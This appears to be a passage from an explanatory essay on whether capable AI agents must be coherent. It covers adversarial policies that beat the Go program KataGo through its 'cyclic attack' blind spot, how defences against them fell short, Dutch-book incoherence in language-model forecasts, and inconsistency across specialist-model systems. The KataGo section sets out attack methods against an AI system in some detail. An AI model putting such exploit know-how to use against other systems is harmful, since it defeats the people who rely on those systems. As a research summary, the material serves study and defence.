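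H = ½ [ (1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ) ].

If the agent can tolerate reversals worth up to one step's full reward (ε = 1) and its model may be wrong by 1%, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Reducing the error to 0.01% extends the horizon to 101 steps, so the model must be about a hundred times as accurate for the agent to plan about ten times as far.

The machine with the swapped settings shows that nobody can improve this formula without knowing more about the environment. At a horizon of 11, the safe setting is worth 11 and the risky one exactly 10. In most environments, the reversal is smaller than the formula allows. In one of the paper's numerical examples, the largest reversal was 0.66, while the formula's upper limit was 8.79.

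### Beating a superhuman Go program

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory, and a player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest Go program with public code, has the rules built in, so its model of what a move does to the board is exact. It is weaker at judging who will win from a given position. A neural network trained through self-play estimates this and suggests moves, and a search through possible continuations refines both.

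In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs purely to defeat the Go program KataGo. Each adversary practised against a fixed copy of KataGo and could test how KataGo's network evaluated any position, but could not see the network's internal settings. When the adversary looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points under the computer rules. It was trained with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing while the result was still open, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

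They trained another adversary against the patched program, and it found a different weakness. In what the researchers call a cyclic attack, the adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds and captures the ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

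The adversary beats KataGo but loses to human amateurs, who would have no chance against KataGo. These results form a circle among three players, as in rock-paper-scissors, and no single player has circular preferences.

People can also use the trick. A Go expert on the team learned it from the adversary's games and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The expert also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost certainly beat anyone.

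### What the defences achieved

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already introduced the first, starting a small share of the program's practice games from positions that arise in cyclic attacks. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds in which an adversary looked for new attacks and KataGo trained against each one. For the third, they built a Go program on a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case the vulnerability came from the design of KataGo's network. On their website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, they rate this program just below superhuman strength.

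The table gives the win rates of cyclic adversaries. Search is the number of steps in KataGo's look-ahead before each move, and even 4,096 steps make an undefended KataGo much stronger than the best humans. The results for 2022 and May 2023 come from Wang and colleagues, the 27% from *Adversarial policies in Go*, and the rest from Tseng and colleagues.

| Program under attack | Search per move | Adversary's win rate |
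|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on cyclic positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more such training | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, more such training | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
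| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences worked well against attacks that KataGo had faced in training. The original adversary stopped winning against the trained networks, and after the nine rounds KataGo beat every adversary from the earlier rounds. But each time the researchers trained a new adversary, it found another way to win, usually with a ring of a slightly different size or shape. People find these variants equally easy to defend against. One adversary found a new trick that gets KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit. It won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at a search of 512, but did less well against deeper search.

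More search reduces KataGo's losses but doesn't eliminate them. With a search of 10 million, which takes over an hour per move on powerful home hardware, the undefended KataGo still lost 36 of 50 games. Combining training with search looks more promising in some cases. One new adversary won 81% of games against the nine-round KataGo when KataGo used a search of 512, but only 4% when it used 4,096. Tseng and colleagues think training against a large enough variety of attacks might eventually protect a Go program fully.

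The newest network they attacked dates from May 2024, so we can't tell from their win rates how later versions would do. In ordinary play, KataGo remains far ahead of people. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played KataGo in a three-game match with a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points. The Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报 reported in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) that Shin lost the first game badly and won the second by 4.5 points, by simplifying the board early and protecting the lead. KataGo had 20 seconds per move, while Shin had five hours per game. Shin won the match 2–1, according to 台灣大紀元's *圍棋第一人 申真諝2：1擊退AI* (2026).

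A month later Ke Jie, who has won eight world titles, said in a livestream that people can now beat the best Go programs by "playing the fool". According to *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Ke described making chaotic moves that the program follows until it collapses, and said this works even if the program starts with nine extra stones. Ke gave no count of games, but his description fits what Wang and colleagues measured. Someone who knows KataGo's blind spot could give it a head start and win, even though the best human player needs a head start to beat it at normal Go.

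### Is a blunder a dominated choice?

Bales supported the premise that capable agents will not make dominated choices by linking competence with not being exploitable. The Go program KataGo is hard to reconcile with that premise. Its developer trained it only to play Go against opponents who are trying to win, and it plays far better than people do, but a weak player can still beat it repeatedly.

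Whether KataGo's blunders are dominated choices depends on the decision table used. Suppose KataGo has a winning position, so some plan would win against every possible reply, but it follows a plan that beats nearly everyone and loses to the cyclic attack. If the table records only wins and losses and has a column for each way the opponent might play, KataGo's plan is dominated. But by that standard, anyone who throws away a winning position makes a dominated choice. Perfect play in Go is far beyond any computer, so if the premise uses this standard, it is false of every Go player, human or machine.

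The premise is more plausible if it means that capable agents avoid choices that are dominated according to their own estimates. KataGo may come close to satisfying this version, since it chooses moves that its search rates highly. It can do so and still lose almost every game to an opponent that has studied its mistakes. It loses because the opponent knows something useful about its judgement, as the bookmaker did about the host, not because it is incoherent.

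The comparison with the game show is imperfect because KataGo is not missing any facts about the game. The rules determine who should win from every position, and a program with unlimited time could correct every estimate by working backwards from the end of the game. In that sense, KataGo's confidence in its ring of stones conflicts with the rules programmed into it. Like the agent that had not yet thought hard about the job abroad, KataGo has not worked out everything that follows from those rules, and an opponent can win by working out a small part of it first.

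Either way, the remedy is for KataGo to judge rings of stones better. KataGo already has a fixed objective, which counts both winning and the margin of victory, according to another report in 羊城晚报, *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026). Losing to the adversary gives its developer no reason to change that objective or extend it to anything outside Go. The developer did face the pressure that Omohundro described, and began training KataGo on cyclic positions after the attack became known, but that is pressure to make KataGo's judgement more accurate.

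KataGo's mistake doesn't refute Yudkowsky's forecast either, because the forecast applies only to an AI that does nothing people can recognise as running in circles. An amateur can see that KataGo's ring is in danger, but would call the mistake bad play and would not doubt that KataGo was trying to win.

KataGo's network also stays fixed between games, so the same trick works a thousand times in a row. A person who lost a few games this way would start to watch for rings. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update a program while its opponents are still learning to beat it, which might make a weakness much less useful to them. It is not clear whether the program could repair its weaknesses faster than opponents found them. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training KataGo to resist them, but the last attack still worked.

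## Language models that give probabilities one question at a time

A language model usually answers each person in a separate session. If one person asks how likely rain is tomorrow and another asks how likely it is to stay dry, the same network answers both, but neither session has a record of the other. Each answer is coherent in its own small world, because 60% for rain implies 40% for dry weather. But if the second session gives 50% for dry weather, the two probabilities add up to 110%, and the model is in the same position as the bettor who priced both sides at 51 cents.

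Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured how large such disagreements are in forecasts of share prices. They picked 50 trading dates from late 2025 and two stocks for each date, for a total of 100 "stock-days". For each stock-day, they showed a model the stock's last 60 daily returns, scaled to have a standard deviation of 1, without naming the company. They divided the next day's return into four ranges: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, and 1 or more. These ranges combine into 14 events, such as "between −1 and 1", not counting the impossible event and the certain one. They asked each question about an event in a fresh session, and the model replied with a probability to four decimal places. Using 15 models and many variants of the questions, they collected 365,100 answers.

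### Finding the best bets

To measure incoherence, they calculated what a bettor could guarantee by betting at the model's stated probabilities. Let pᵢ be the stated probability of event i, and let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't. In the basic experiment, the outcomes are the four ranges. A bettor who stakes bᵢ on event i pays bᵢpᵢ and receives bᵢ if the event happens. A negative stake means that the bettor sells the ticket instead of buying it. The arbitrage profit is

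max over b of [ min over j of Σ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], where Σ|bᵢ| ≤ 1.

The inner part is the bettor's profit in the worst outcome, and the outer part maximises that profit over the possible stakes. Total stakes are limited because a bettor with a sure profit could otherwise increase it indefinitely. This is a linear program, which computers can solve exactly. By Bruno de Finetti's Dutch book theorem, this maximum profit is zero exactly when the stated probabilities fit some probability distribution.

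In one of Andrews and Sarkar's examples, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a stock return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to a return between −1 and 1. The first two add up to only 0.7833. A bettor can buy a third of a ticket on each of the two smaller ranges for 0.2611 in total and sell a third of a ticket on the combined range for 0.2722. The payouts cancel whatever the stock does, so the bettor keeps about 0.011 per unit staked.

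The arbitrage profit also measures how far the answers are from coherence. It is the smallest number d such that changing each answer by at most d can make them coherent. In the example, raising the first two probabilities by 0.0111 and lowering the third by 0.0111 gives 0.4111 + 0.3944 = 0.8056, apart from rounding. This adjustment changes only the forecaster's probabilities, not its goals.

### How incoherent the models were

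The most coherent model was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. Its mean arbitrage profit was 0.002 per unit staked. The profit was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on six. Rounding to four decimal places could account for only 0.00005. The least coherent model, Mistral Small 3.2, had a mean of 0.199, so on average at least one of its 14 answers would have to move by about 20 percentage points to make the set coherent.

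More capable models were not reliably more coherent on this task. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, did worse than GPT-OSS-120B, although they are newer and much more capable in general. Andrews and Sarkar ran every model at its provider's default settings, so other settings might change the order.

The models differed much less in accuracy. Andrews and Sarkar measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and the models' scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Still, ranking the models by coherence and by accuracy gave nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.91, so the more coherent models also tended to forecast better. This need not hold for other forecasters, since someone certain that every share would rise by exactly 150% tomorrow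 would be perfectly coherent but almost certainly wrong.

Andrews and Sarkar then varied the questions for GPT-OSS-120B, while keeping the 14 events the same.

| Change to the question | Effect on arbitrage profit |
|---|---|
| State how often past returns fell in each range | Lower |
| Tell the model to count this itself, then apply judgement | Much higher |
| Name the company | Slightly higher |
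| Name the company and add a news headline | Much higher |
| Ask about an event and its opposite together | Lower |
| Ask about all 14 events together | Almost zero |
| Average five answers to each question | Slightly lower |

The effect of the counting instructions is surprising, because past frequencies always add up correctly. A model that counted correctly and reported the frequencies unchanged would have been coherent, so the errors must come from miscounting or from separate judgements in each session.

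They also added notes from the person asking, most of which should have made no difference, such as a mention of that morning's coffee or of a phone battery at 70%. Most of the notes made the answers less coherent. Coherence fell most when the person said they felt optimistic, or when they admitted to knowing little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of "around 70%". Such irrelevant details could multiply the arbitrage profit by about ten.

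Random variation explains little of this, since GPT-OSS-120B answered 95% of the questions the same way all five times. Most of its inconsistencies are stable enough for a bettor to find in advance.

### Why a longer list can only look worse

Adding events to the list can never reduce the arbitrage profit, because the bettor doesn't have to bet on the new ones. A model that answers 50% to every question is coherent if the only questions are whether the return will be below zero and whether it will be zero or more. If we add a question about each of the four ranges, the bettor can sell a quarter of a ticket on each range, collect 4 × ¼ × 0.50 = 0.50, and pay out 0.25 because exactly one range occurs. The profit rises from zero to 0.25, although the model still answers 50% to every question.

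Unrelated questions add little to a bettor's profit. If a bettor has one list of events about stock A and another about stock B, the best plan is to stake everything on the more profitable list, so the combined profit is the larger of the two. Questions that link the lists, such as whether both stocks will rise, give the bettor new combinations to bet on. When Andrews and Sarkar added 16 linking questions, the average profit rose by 0.0024, more than the whole profit in the basic experiment. Questions that linked several days had a similar effect.

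Those comparisons changed the number of questions as well as the links between them, so Andrews and Sarkar also compared lists of equal length. Some lists contained all the pieces of one event, such as the four ways stock A could land in a given range while stock B landed in any of its own. Other lists spread the same number of questions across different events. Profits were higher with the complete lists, by 0.001 for two stocks and 0.002 for two days.

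A profit of zero on a list of questions therefore shows only that the answers fit at least one probability distribution. The model might not use that distribution to answer the next question. An experiment cannot rule this out by asking about every event, because four ranges on each of four days give 256 outcomes, which combine into about 10⁷⁷ events.

### Checking one rule at a time

An earlier paper, *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024), tested whether language models' answers to questions about real events followed ten consistency rules. For instance, the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1, and rewording a question must not change the answer. Under another rule, the probability of P multiplied by the probability of Q given P must equal the probability of both P and Q.

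They also measured violations by a bettor's guaranteed profit, but against a market maker whose prices move as the bettor trades. If a model gives probability p to an event and q to its opposite, the profit is

−2 ln[ √(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q) ].

Answers of 0.5 and 0.6 give a profit of 0.010, while 0.89 and 0.01 give 0.057. Each pair's sum is 0.1 away from 1, so Andrews and Sarkar's measure would give 0.05 for both. Paleka and colleagues wanted a measure that gives more weight to errors near certainty, since it usually matters more whether a risk is 1% or 11% than whether it is 50% or 60%.

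They counted any profit of 0.01 or more as a failure. By that standard, o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed the test of opposites on 58% of the questions from forecasting sites. Models that did well on conditional probabilities also tended to forecast well, with correlations of 0.92 on the questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on questions from news articles. For the test of opposites, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36 respectively, so passing one simple check can be almost useless as evidence of accuracy.

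Paleka and colleagues also tried to repair a model's forecasts by asking related questions and adjusting the answers until they agreed. This made the forecasts more consistent under the rule used for the repair, but didn't reliably make them more consistent under other rules or more accurate. The adjusted forecasts could also still break the rule used for the repair. For example, if a model answers 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a rewording and 0.7 to a rewording of the rewording, adjusting each neighbouring pair gives about 0.55 for the first question and 0.65 for the second, although the two answers should be equal.

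*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (November 2026) reports better results from a different repair. Its method puts a cluster of related questions to a forecasting agent and reconciles the answers using the agent's reasoning as well as its numbers. This improved both consistency and accuracy. One possible reason is that conflicting numbers alone don't show which one is wrong, but the reasoning may show that one session overlooked something.

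### Results on newer models

In October 2026, *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested whether the probabilities given by seven recent models obey the law of total probability. In one example, several sources report on whether a factory will close, and the model sees each source's past record. In separate sessions, Potash asked the model how likely the factory is to close, how likely it is that a certain newspaper is careful, how likely the closure is if the newspaper is careful, and how likely it is if the newspaper is careless. The correct answers satisfy 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. Potash compared each model's direct answer about the closure with the probability implied by its other answers.

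The average gap was 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro were clearly inconsistent in ways that persisted after rewording. More reasoning did not mean more coherence, since the two best models used about 400 to 500 reasoning tokens per answer and DeepSeek V4-Pro used about 16,900. The direction of the errors also varied between questions, so no fixed correction would remove them.

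These gaps are small, but coherence is easier here than in forecasting shares, because the records and stated rates determine the answers to many of the questions. On those questions, a model that calculates each probability correctly will be coherent even without access to its other answers. All seven models were close to perfect on the simplest questions of this kind. The gaps were larger when the records used words such as "usually", or when the claim depended on several smaller ones. A forecast of tomorrow's share price has no correct figure to calculate, so agreement between sessions has to come from something else.

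### Who loses the money?

Nobody earned the profits that Andrews and Sarkar calculated, as they point out. The models stated probabilities but never accepted a bet, and no market offered bets at those odds. A trading fee of half a percent of the amount staked would also remove the profit against GPT-OSS-120B on about 85 of the 100 stock-days.

A model might also act on something other than the probability it states. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden enemy in the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social experiments. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision. For the most capable models, a single number inferred from some of the answers predicted the others well, and the stated probability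 alone provided over 90% of that predictive power. The stated probability predicted the decisions of weak models much less well.

Some decisions offered the same choice in different words. A model might be told to act if the probability was above a third, to decide whether to take a bet that won two points or lost one, or to treat a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm. Weaker models often needed to be more confident to act when the action was called a bet. They might therefore refuse bets that a bookmaker, relying on their stated probabilities, expected them to take. This effect had largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models Smolin and Wilder compared on this point.

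Two other papers found a looser connection between stated beliefs and behaviour. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found that models' medical decisions contained information about the diagnosis that their stated probabilities left out, although the gap was small for the strongest models. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) followed models as they reasoned about moves in a simple grid world, and found that changes in the beliefs they reported did not consistently explain changes in the moves they preferred.

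Even if each session would bet at its stated odds, the separate sessions may not amount to one agent. Two people who quote different odds on an election are not jointly irrational, even though a bookmaker can profit by trading with both. Smolin and Wilder tested how much of the variation in models' answers comes from differences between sessions. They had two models reason about a case several times and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers came from which reasoning a session happened to follow.

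For the coherence argument, though, it matters more whether the sessions bet with the same money than whether they belong to a single mind. If a company uses a thousand sessions of one model to quote prices from one account, a bettor can exploit inconsistent prices by buying from one session and selling to another, and the company loses money whatever happens. If a thousand customers each ask one question and place their own bets, the inconsistency doesn't cause any of them a sure loss. Pressure to remove it then has to come from customers or developers who care about accuracy.

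### Goldstein's argument that the problem is permanent

In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein argues that no amount of training can fully remove the problem, because it comes from how a language model produces words. The model gives each possible next word a probability, and the system then outputs the most probable word or picks one at random in proportion to the probabilities. So when someone asks how likely an event is, the system gives a likely answer to the question, which may not be a good estimate of the event's probability.

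Suppose A and B cannot both happen, and the model divides its confidence among three hypotheses about their chances.

| | Weight | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hypothesis | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Second hypothesis | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Third hypothesis | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Most probable answer | | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Weighted average | | 21% | 25% | 46% |

Each hypothesis is coherent, but the most probable answers to the three questions are not coherent together. The answers for A and for B come from the first hypothesis, because the other two give different answers from each other. For "A or B", those two both give 30%, and together they are more probable than the first. If the model prices $100 tickets in this way, it will buy a ticket on A for $30 and one on B for $40, and sell a ticket on "A or B" for $30. It loses $40 whatever happens. A person with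 the same uncertainty would use the weighted averages, and the averages for A and B sum to the average for "A or B".

The same mechanism can produce a money pump. If the model spreads its confidence over several rankings of three options, a majority of that confidence can favour A over B, another majority B over C, and another C over A, as can happen when a committee votes on three proposals. The problem gets worse when the system picks its words at random, because it may then answer the same question differently each time.

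Goldstein assumes that the probabilities of the model's words reflect a consistent view of the propositions they express, as they do in the table, and that the model remains unsure which number to state. Goldstein defends the second assumption by pointing out that training rewards a model for predicting varied human text and discourages extreme confidence about the next word.

The second assumption looks doubtful for current models. A model can be unsure whether A will happen but almost certain that the right thing to write is "21%", especially if it works out the average before answering. Goldstein considers this possibility and replies that it goes against the spirit of predicting text. But GPT-OSS-120B, which reasons before it answers, nearly always gave the same number when Andrews and Sarkar repeated a question. If it gives each of three answers more than two-thirds of the time, and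 its words reflect one consistent view, some single hypothesis must produce all three answers, so they will be coherent. Its actual answers were incoherent, so Goldstein's first assumption, that the sessions express one consistent view, is probably false. A later section considers whether training reduces this inconsistency.

Another option is to look for the model's beliefs inside it. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) define a model's degree of belief in a claim as its probability of answering yes, divided by its probability of answering either yes or no. They argue that coherence is not required of a model trained only to imitate text, because the text is not coherent either, but that it is required of a model further trained to be truthful. Goldstein replies that coherent probabilities inside a model will not protect it if it still accepts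 losing bets in the text it produces.

The best reply, which Goldstein largely accepts, is to let the model see its earlier answers. If a conversation already contains 30% for A and 40% for B, a capable model can be certain that "A or B" is 70%. Andrews and Sarkar's results support this reply, because asking GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 events together removed almost all of the arbitrage profit. On this view, the coherent agent is the model in one conversation, and a new conversation may contain a different agent.

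Goldstein concludes that systems built on predicting the next word may never become expected-utility maximisers, and suggests that people might use money pumps to drain the resources of a dangerous one. But an opponent could exploit such a system only by repeatedly reaching sessions that had no record of the others. If the sessions shared a list of past prices for the events the system trades on, and checked it before each new quote, this would stop the trades that depend on forgetting.

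## A system of specialist models

Some AI systems divide a question among several models, and the answers can conflict even when each model's own answers are consistent. Kotawala (2026), in *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent*, describes a system that forecasts which sector will produce the largest stock-market flotation by an American AI start-up in 2026. The sectors are infrastructure, model developers, applications and everything else. Each of four language models estimates the probability for one sector, without information about the other three. Their estimates are 39%, 73%, 67% and 71%. Only one sector can produce the largest flotation, but the probabilities add up to 250%.

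Each specialist is coherent on its own, because any single probability between 0% and 100% is coherent. But if the system bought a $1-payout ticket on each sector at these prices, it would pay $2.50 and get back $1.

Kotawala describes each answer as well calibrated for the question the model received, which seems too generous. One outcome in each group comes true, so over many groups, calibrated answers would add up to 100% on average. In 88 of the 100 similar groups that Kotawala lists, the answers added up to more than 100%. The models apparently tend to overestimate an outcome's probability when asked about that outcome alone.

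### When coherent parts make a coherent whole

Suppose each question belongs to one specialist, and the system copies the specialists' answers into one overall forecast. Let Mₐ be the set of coherent forecasts for specialist a's own questions, and let M* be the set of coherent forecasts for all the questions together. Kotawala proves that coherence of every part guarantees coherence of the whole if and only if

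M* = M₁ × M₂ × … × Mₖ.

The product on the right contains every forecast the system could assemble by taking one coherent forecast from each of its k specialists. It equals M* when no logical constraint links one specialist's questions to another's.

For example, one specialist might give the probability p of rain tomorrow, and another the probability q that the home side wins a match. Every pair of numbers between 0 and 1 fits some probability distribution, such as the one that treats the two events as independent. M* is therefore the whole square of possible pairs, and the specialists cannot contradict each other. This is true even if rain helps the home side, because a statistical connection does not rule out any pair of answers.

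Suppose one specialist gives the probability p that a Republican wins an election, and another gives the probability q that a Democrat wins. A Republican and a Democrat can't both win, so M* contains only the pairs with p + q ≤ 1, which fill half the square. If both specialists answer 0.6, each answer is coherent on its own, but the pair is incoherent because the probabilities sum to 1.2.

The proof has two cases. If M* equals the product, any forecast the system assembles from coherent parts is in the product, and therefore in M*. If they differ, the product contains some forecast r that is not in M*, because every coherent forecast of the whole has coherent parts. If each specialist then gives the part of r that covers its own questions, every specialist is coherent but the system assembles r, which is incoherent. In the election example, r is the pair (0.6, 0.6).

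The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions, and Kotawala presents the underlying mathematics as classical. It concerns only what coherent parts can guarantee, so specialists with linked questions may still happen to give consistent answers, such as 0.6 and 0.4.

### How often the specialists disagreed

To find out how often this happens, Kotawala used 469 groups of linked questions, some from Paleka and colleagues' collection and some from the prediction market Polymarket. Four models (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 70B) answered every question eight times. Kotawala averaged each model's answers to each question, then adjusted the averages to make each model coherent within each group. Each question was then randomly assigned to one of the four models, four times per group, which produced 1,876 assembled forecasts. Any incoherence in these forecasts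 therefore came from mixing the models.

| Questions in the group | Rule linking the answers | Forecasts | Share incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list of outcomes, exactly one of which happens | They add up to 1 | 268 | 94% |
| An event and its opposite | They add up to 1 | 536 | 66% |
| Two events, and whether at least one happens | The third is at least the larger of the first two and at most their sum | 536 | 43% |
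| Two events, and whether both happen | The third is at most the smaller of the first two and at least their sum minus 1 | 536 | 33% |

The differences arise partly because some rules are stricter than others. If two events have probabilities of 50% and 40%, the probability of both can be anything from 0% to 40%, whereas the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to exactly 100%. About a quarter of the time, both questions go to the same model by chance, which lowers the figure for opposites.

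Kotawala measured how incoherent an assembled forecast was by its distance from the nearest coherent one, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the probabilities. For the two answers of 0.6, the nearest coherent pair is (0.5, 0.5), at a distance of 0.14. The flotation forecast is 0.75 from the nearest coherent forecast. The average distance for the lists of outcomes was 0.118.

Kotawala repeated the test on these lists with a stronger panel, which included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 with its reasoning switched off. The average distance fell to 0.072, but 97.8% of the forecasts were still incoherent. Newer models now outperform both.

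Differences between models explain only part of the disagreement. When Kotawala used four separate runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 as the four specialists, 22% to 60% of the average distance remained, depending on the type of link. Andrews and Sarkar found similar disagreement between sessions of one model.

These experiments assigned questions at random, which a real system might not do. In a smaller test with 20 lists of outcomes, a planning model chose a specialist for each outcome and wrote the instructions. The average distance was 0.113, compared with 0.231 for random assignment, but all 20 forecasts were still incoherent.

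### Repair by projection

The system can also repair an incoherent forecast by replacing it with the nearest coherent one, which mathematicians call projection. For a list of exclusive outcomes, this usually means subtracting the same amount from every probability. The flotation forecast is 150 percentage points too high in total, so the system subtracts 37.5 points from each answer, leaving 1.5%, 35.5%, 29.5% and 33.5%. *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability* describes Osherson and Vardi's earlier proposal to use the same repair for panels of judges.

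Dividing every answer by 2.5 would also make the forecast coherent, but would give the least likely sector 16% instead of 1.5%. Coherence alone gives no reason to prefer either method. Projection has the advantage that it never moves the forecast as a whole further from the true probabilities, provided that those probabilities satisfy the declared links. For example, if one of the two parties must win the election, and the true probabilities are 0.3 for the Republican and 0.7 for the Democrat, moving the forecasts from 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.5 and 0.5 reduces the total squared error from 0.10 to 0.08, though the forecast for the Democrat gets worse. The system can make this improvement without access to the true probabilities.

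Kotawala's method requires someone to declare in advance how the questions are linked, in this case that the four sectors exclude one another and cover every possibility. The rules that the probabilities must obey then follow mathematically, and *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) characterises them for any list of events. A mistaken declaration can distort the probabilities. For example, if a list of election candidates leaves out someone who might win, forcing the probabilities to add up to 1 will inflate those of the listed candidates. The method suits systems that record in a fixed format how their questions relate. If the links are only implicit in a conversation between models, something has to find them first, and Kotawala leaves that problem open.

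A system could avoid projection by asking every specialist every question and averaging the answers. An average of coherent forecasts is coherent, so this works as long as each specialist is coherent across all the questions. But with four specialists it takes four times as many answers, which defeats the purpose of dividing the work.

### What the incoherence cost

Kotawala also used 1,770 simulated bets on questions with known results to estimate what the incoherence would cost someone who relied on the forecasts. The bettor divides a budget among the outcomes in proportion to the system's probabilities, and the score is the natural logarithm of the share placed on the outcome that occurred. Projecting the forecasts first raised the average score by 0.115, roughly equivalent to a 12% larger payout. Nearly all the gain came from the less coherent half of the forecasts.

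The average counts a bet as zero unless exactly one outcome came true. On the 1,252 bets where exactly one did, the gain was 0.168. But when the bettor used a rule that itself made the forecasts coherent, projecting them beforehand added only 0.006, too little to distinguish from no gain.

This cost is an average loss on past questions, and no bookmaker collected a sure profit. For lists of exclusive outcomes, it does not measure the cost of betting incoherently, because the bettor divides a budget in proportion to the stated probabilities, which makes the shares add up to 100%. In the flotation example, the least likely of the four sectors gets 16%. The score therefore compares two ways of removing the incoherence, dividing and subtracting. A system that bought every ticket at its stated price would lose far more.

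### Three remedies that fell short

Kotawala tried three other remedies on lists of outcomes. One was to let each specialist search the web before answering. Another was to tell the specialists about the other outcomes and ask them to make sure the probabilities added up to 1. The last was to have another language model reconcile all the answers.

| Remedy | Lists tested | Average distance before | Average distance after | Lists that got worse |
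|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 30 | 0.260 | 0.283 | 20 |
| Telling specialists about the other outcomes | 30 | 0.260 | 0.066 | 5 |
| Another model reconciles the answers | 100 | 0.214 | 0.028 | 7 |
| Projection | 100 | 0.214 | 0 | 0 |

Searching can make the incoherence worse because each specialist finds evidence that seems to support its own outcome. When the question was the world's population in mid-2027, each specialist found estimates of 8.1 to 8.2 billion and gave its own range a probability of about 70%. The specialists' probabilities added up to 222%, compared with 125% before they searched.

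Giving the specialists the list of alternatives helped much more, which supports Kotawala's explanation that they disagree because they lack information about the links. In a larger test, the list reduced the average distance from 0.235 to 0.090, and adding the instruction about the sum made no significant further difference. Each specialist still had to predict the others' answers.

The comparison favours projection, as Kotawala acknowledges, because only projection received the links in a form that a program could apply directly. A capable coordinator can do nearly as well from ordinary language. Kotawala let a planning model question the specialists repeatedly and then submit its own forecast. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the planner, 3% to 5% of the forecasts were incoherent. With GPT-5.5, none of 200 forecasts were incoherent, though it asked six or seven questions for each outcome instead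 of one. The planner removed the incoherence by bringing the answers together in one place, which didn't require a utility function.

### One agent with many small worlds

The specialists in the theorem can also be the small worlds of a single agent, each supplying the probabilities for its own questions. If the agent bets on all of them in the same money, coherence within each small world rules out a Dutch book across them if and only if no logical link connects their questions. There was no such link for the agent that bet on the weather for apples and on football for pencils. There was one for the agent that priced the same cold-weather ticket differently in two settings, because the same ticket must have the same price in both.

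Any shared question therefore removes the guarantee, but the agent might restore it by making its small worlds agree wherever they overlap. Whether this is enough depends on the pattern of the overlaps. Suppose one small world covers rain and traffic, and another covers traffic and whether a guest arrives late. If both give heavy traffic the same probability, the agent can combine them:

P(rain, traffic, late) = P(rain, traffic) × P(late | traffic).

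*Kochen-Specker Contextuality* (2021) describes this as gluing the two distributions together where they overlap.

The method can fail if the small worlds form a ring. Suppose an agent has three small worlds for a party, one for Ann and Bob, one for Bob and Cal, and one for Ann and Cal. In each, both people have a 50% chance of attending, and there is an 80% chance that exactly one of them does. Any two of these small worlds give the person they share the same chance of attending. But at least two of the three people must make the same choice, so at most two of the three pairs can have exactly one person attending. For each pair, a bookmaker can sell the agent an 80-cent ticket that pays $1 if exactly one of the two attends. The agent pays $2.40 and gets back at most $2, so it loses at least 40 cents.

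The agent has to consider all three small worlds together to find this problem, because comparing any two would not reveal it. It can then fix the problem by lowering each 80% to two-thirds.

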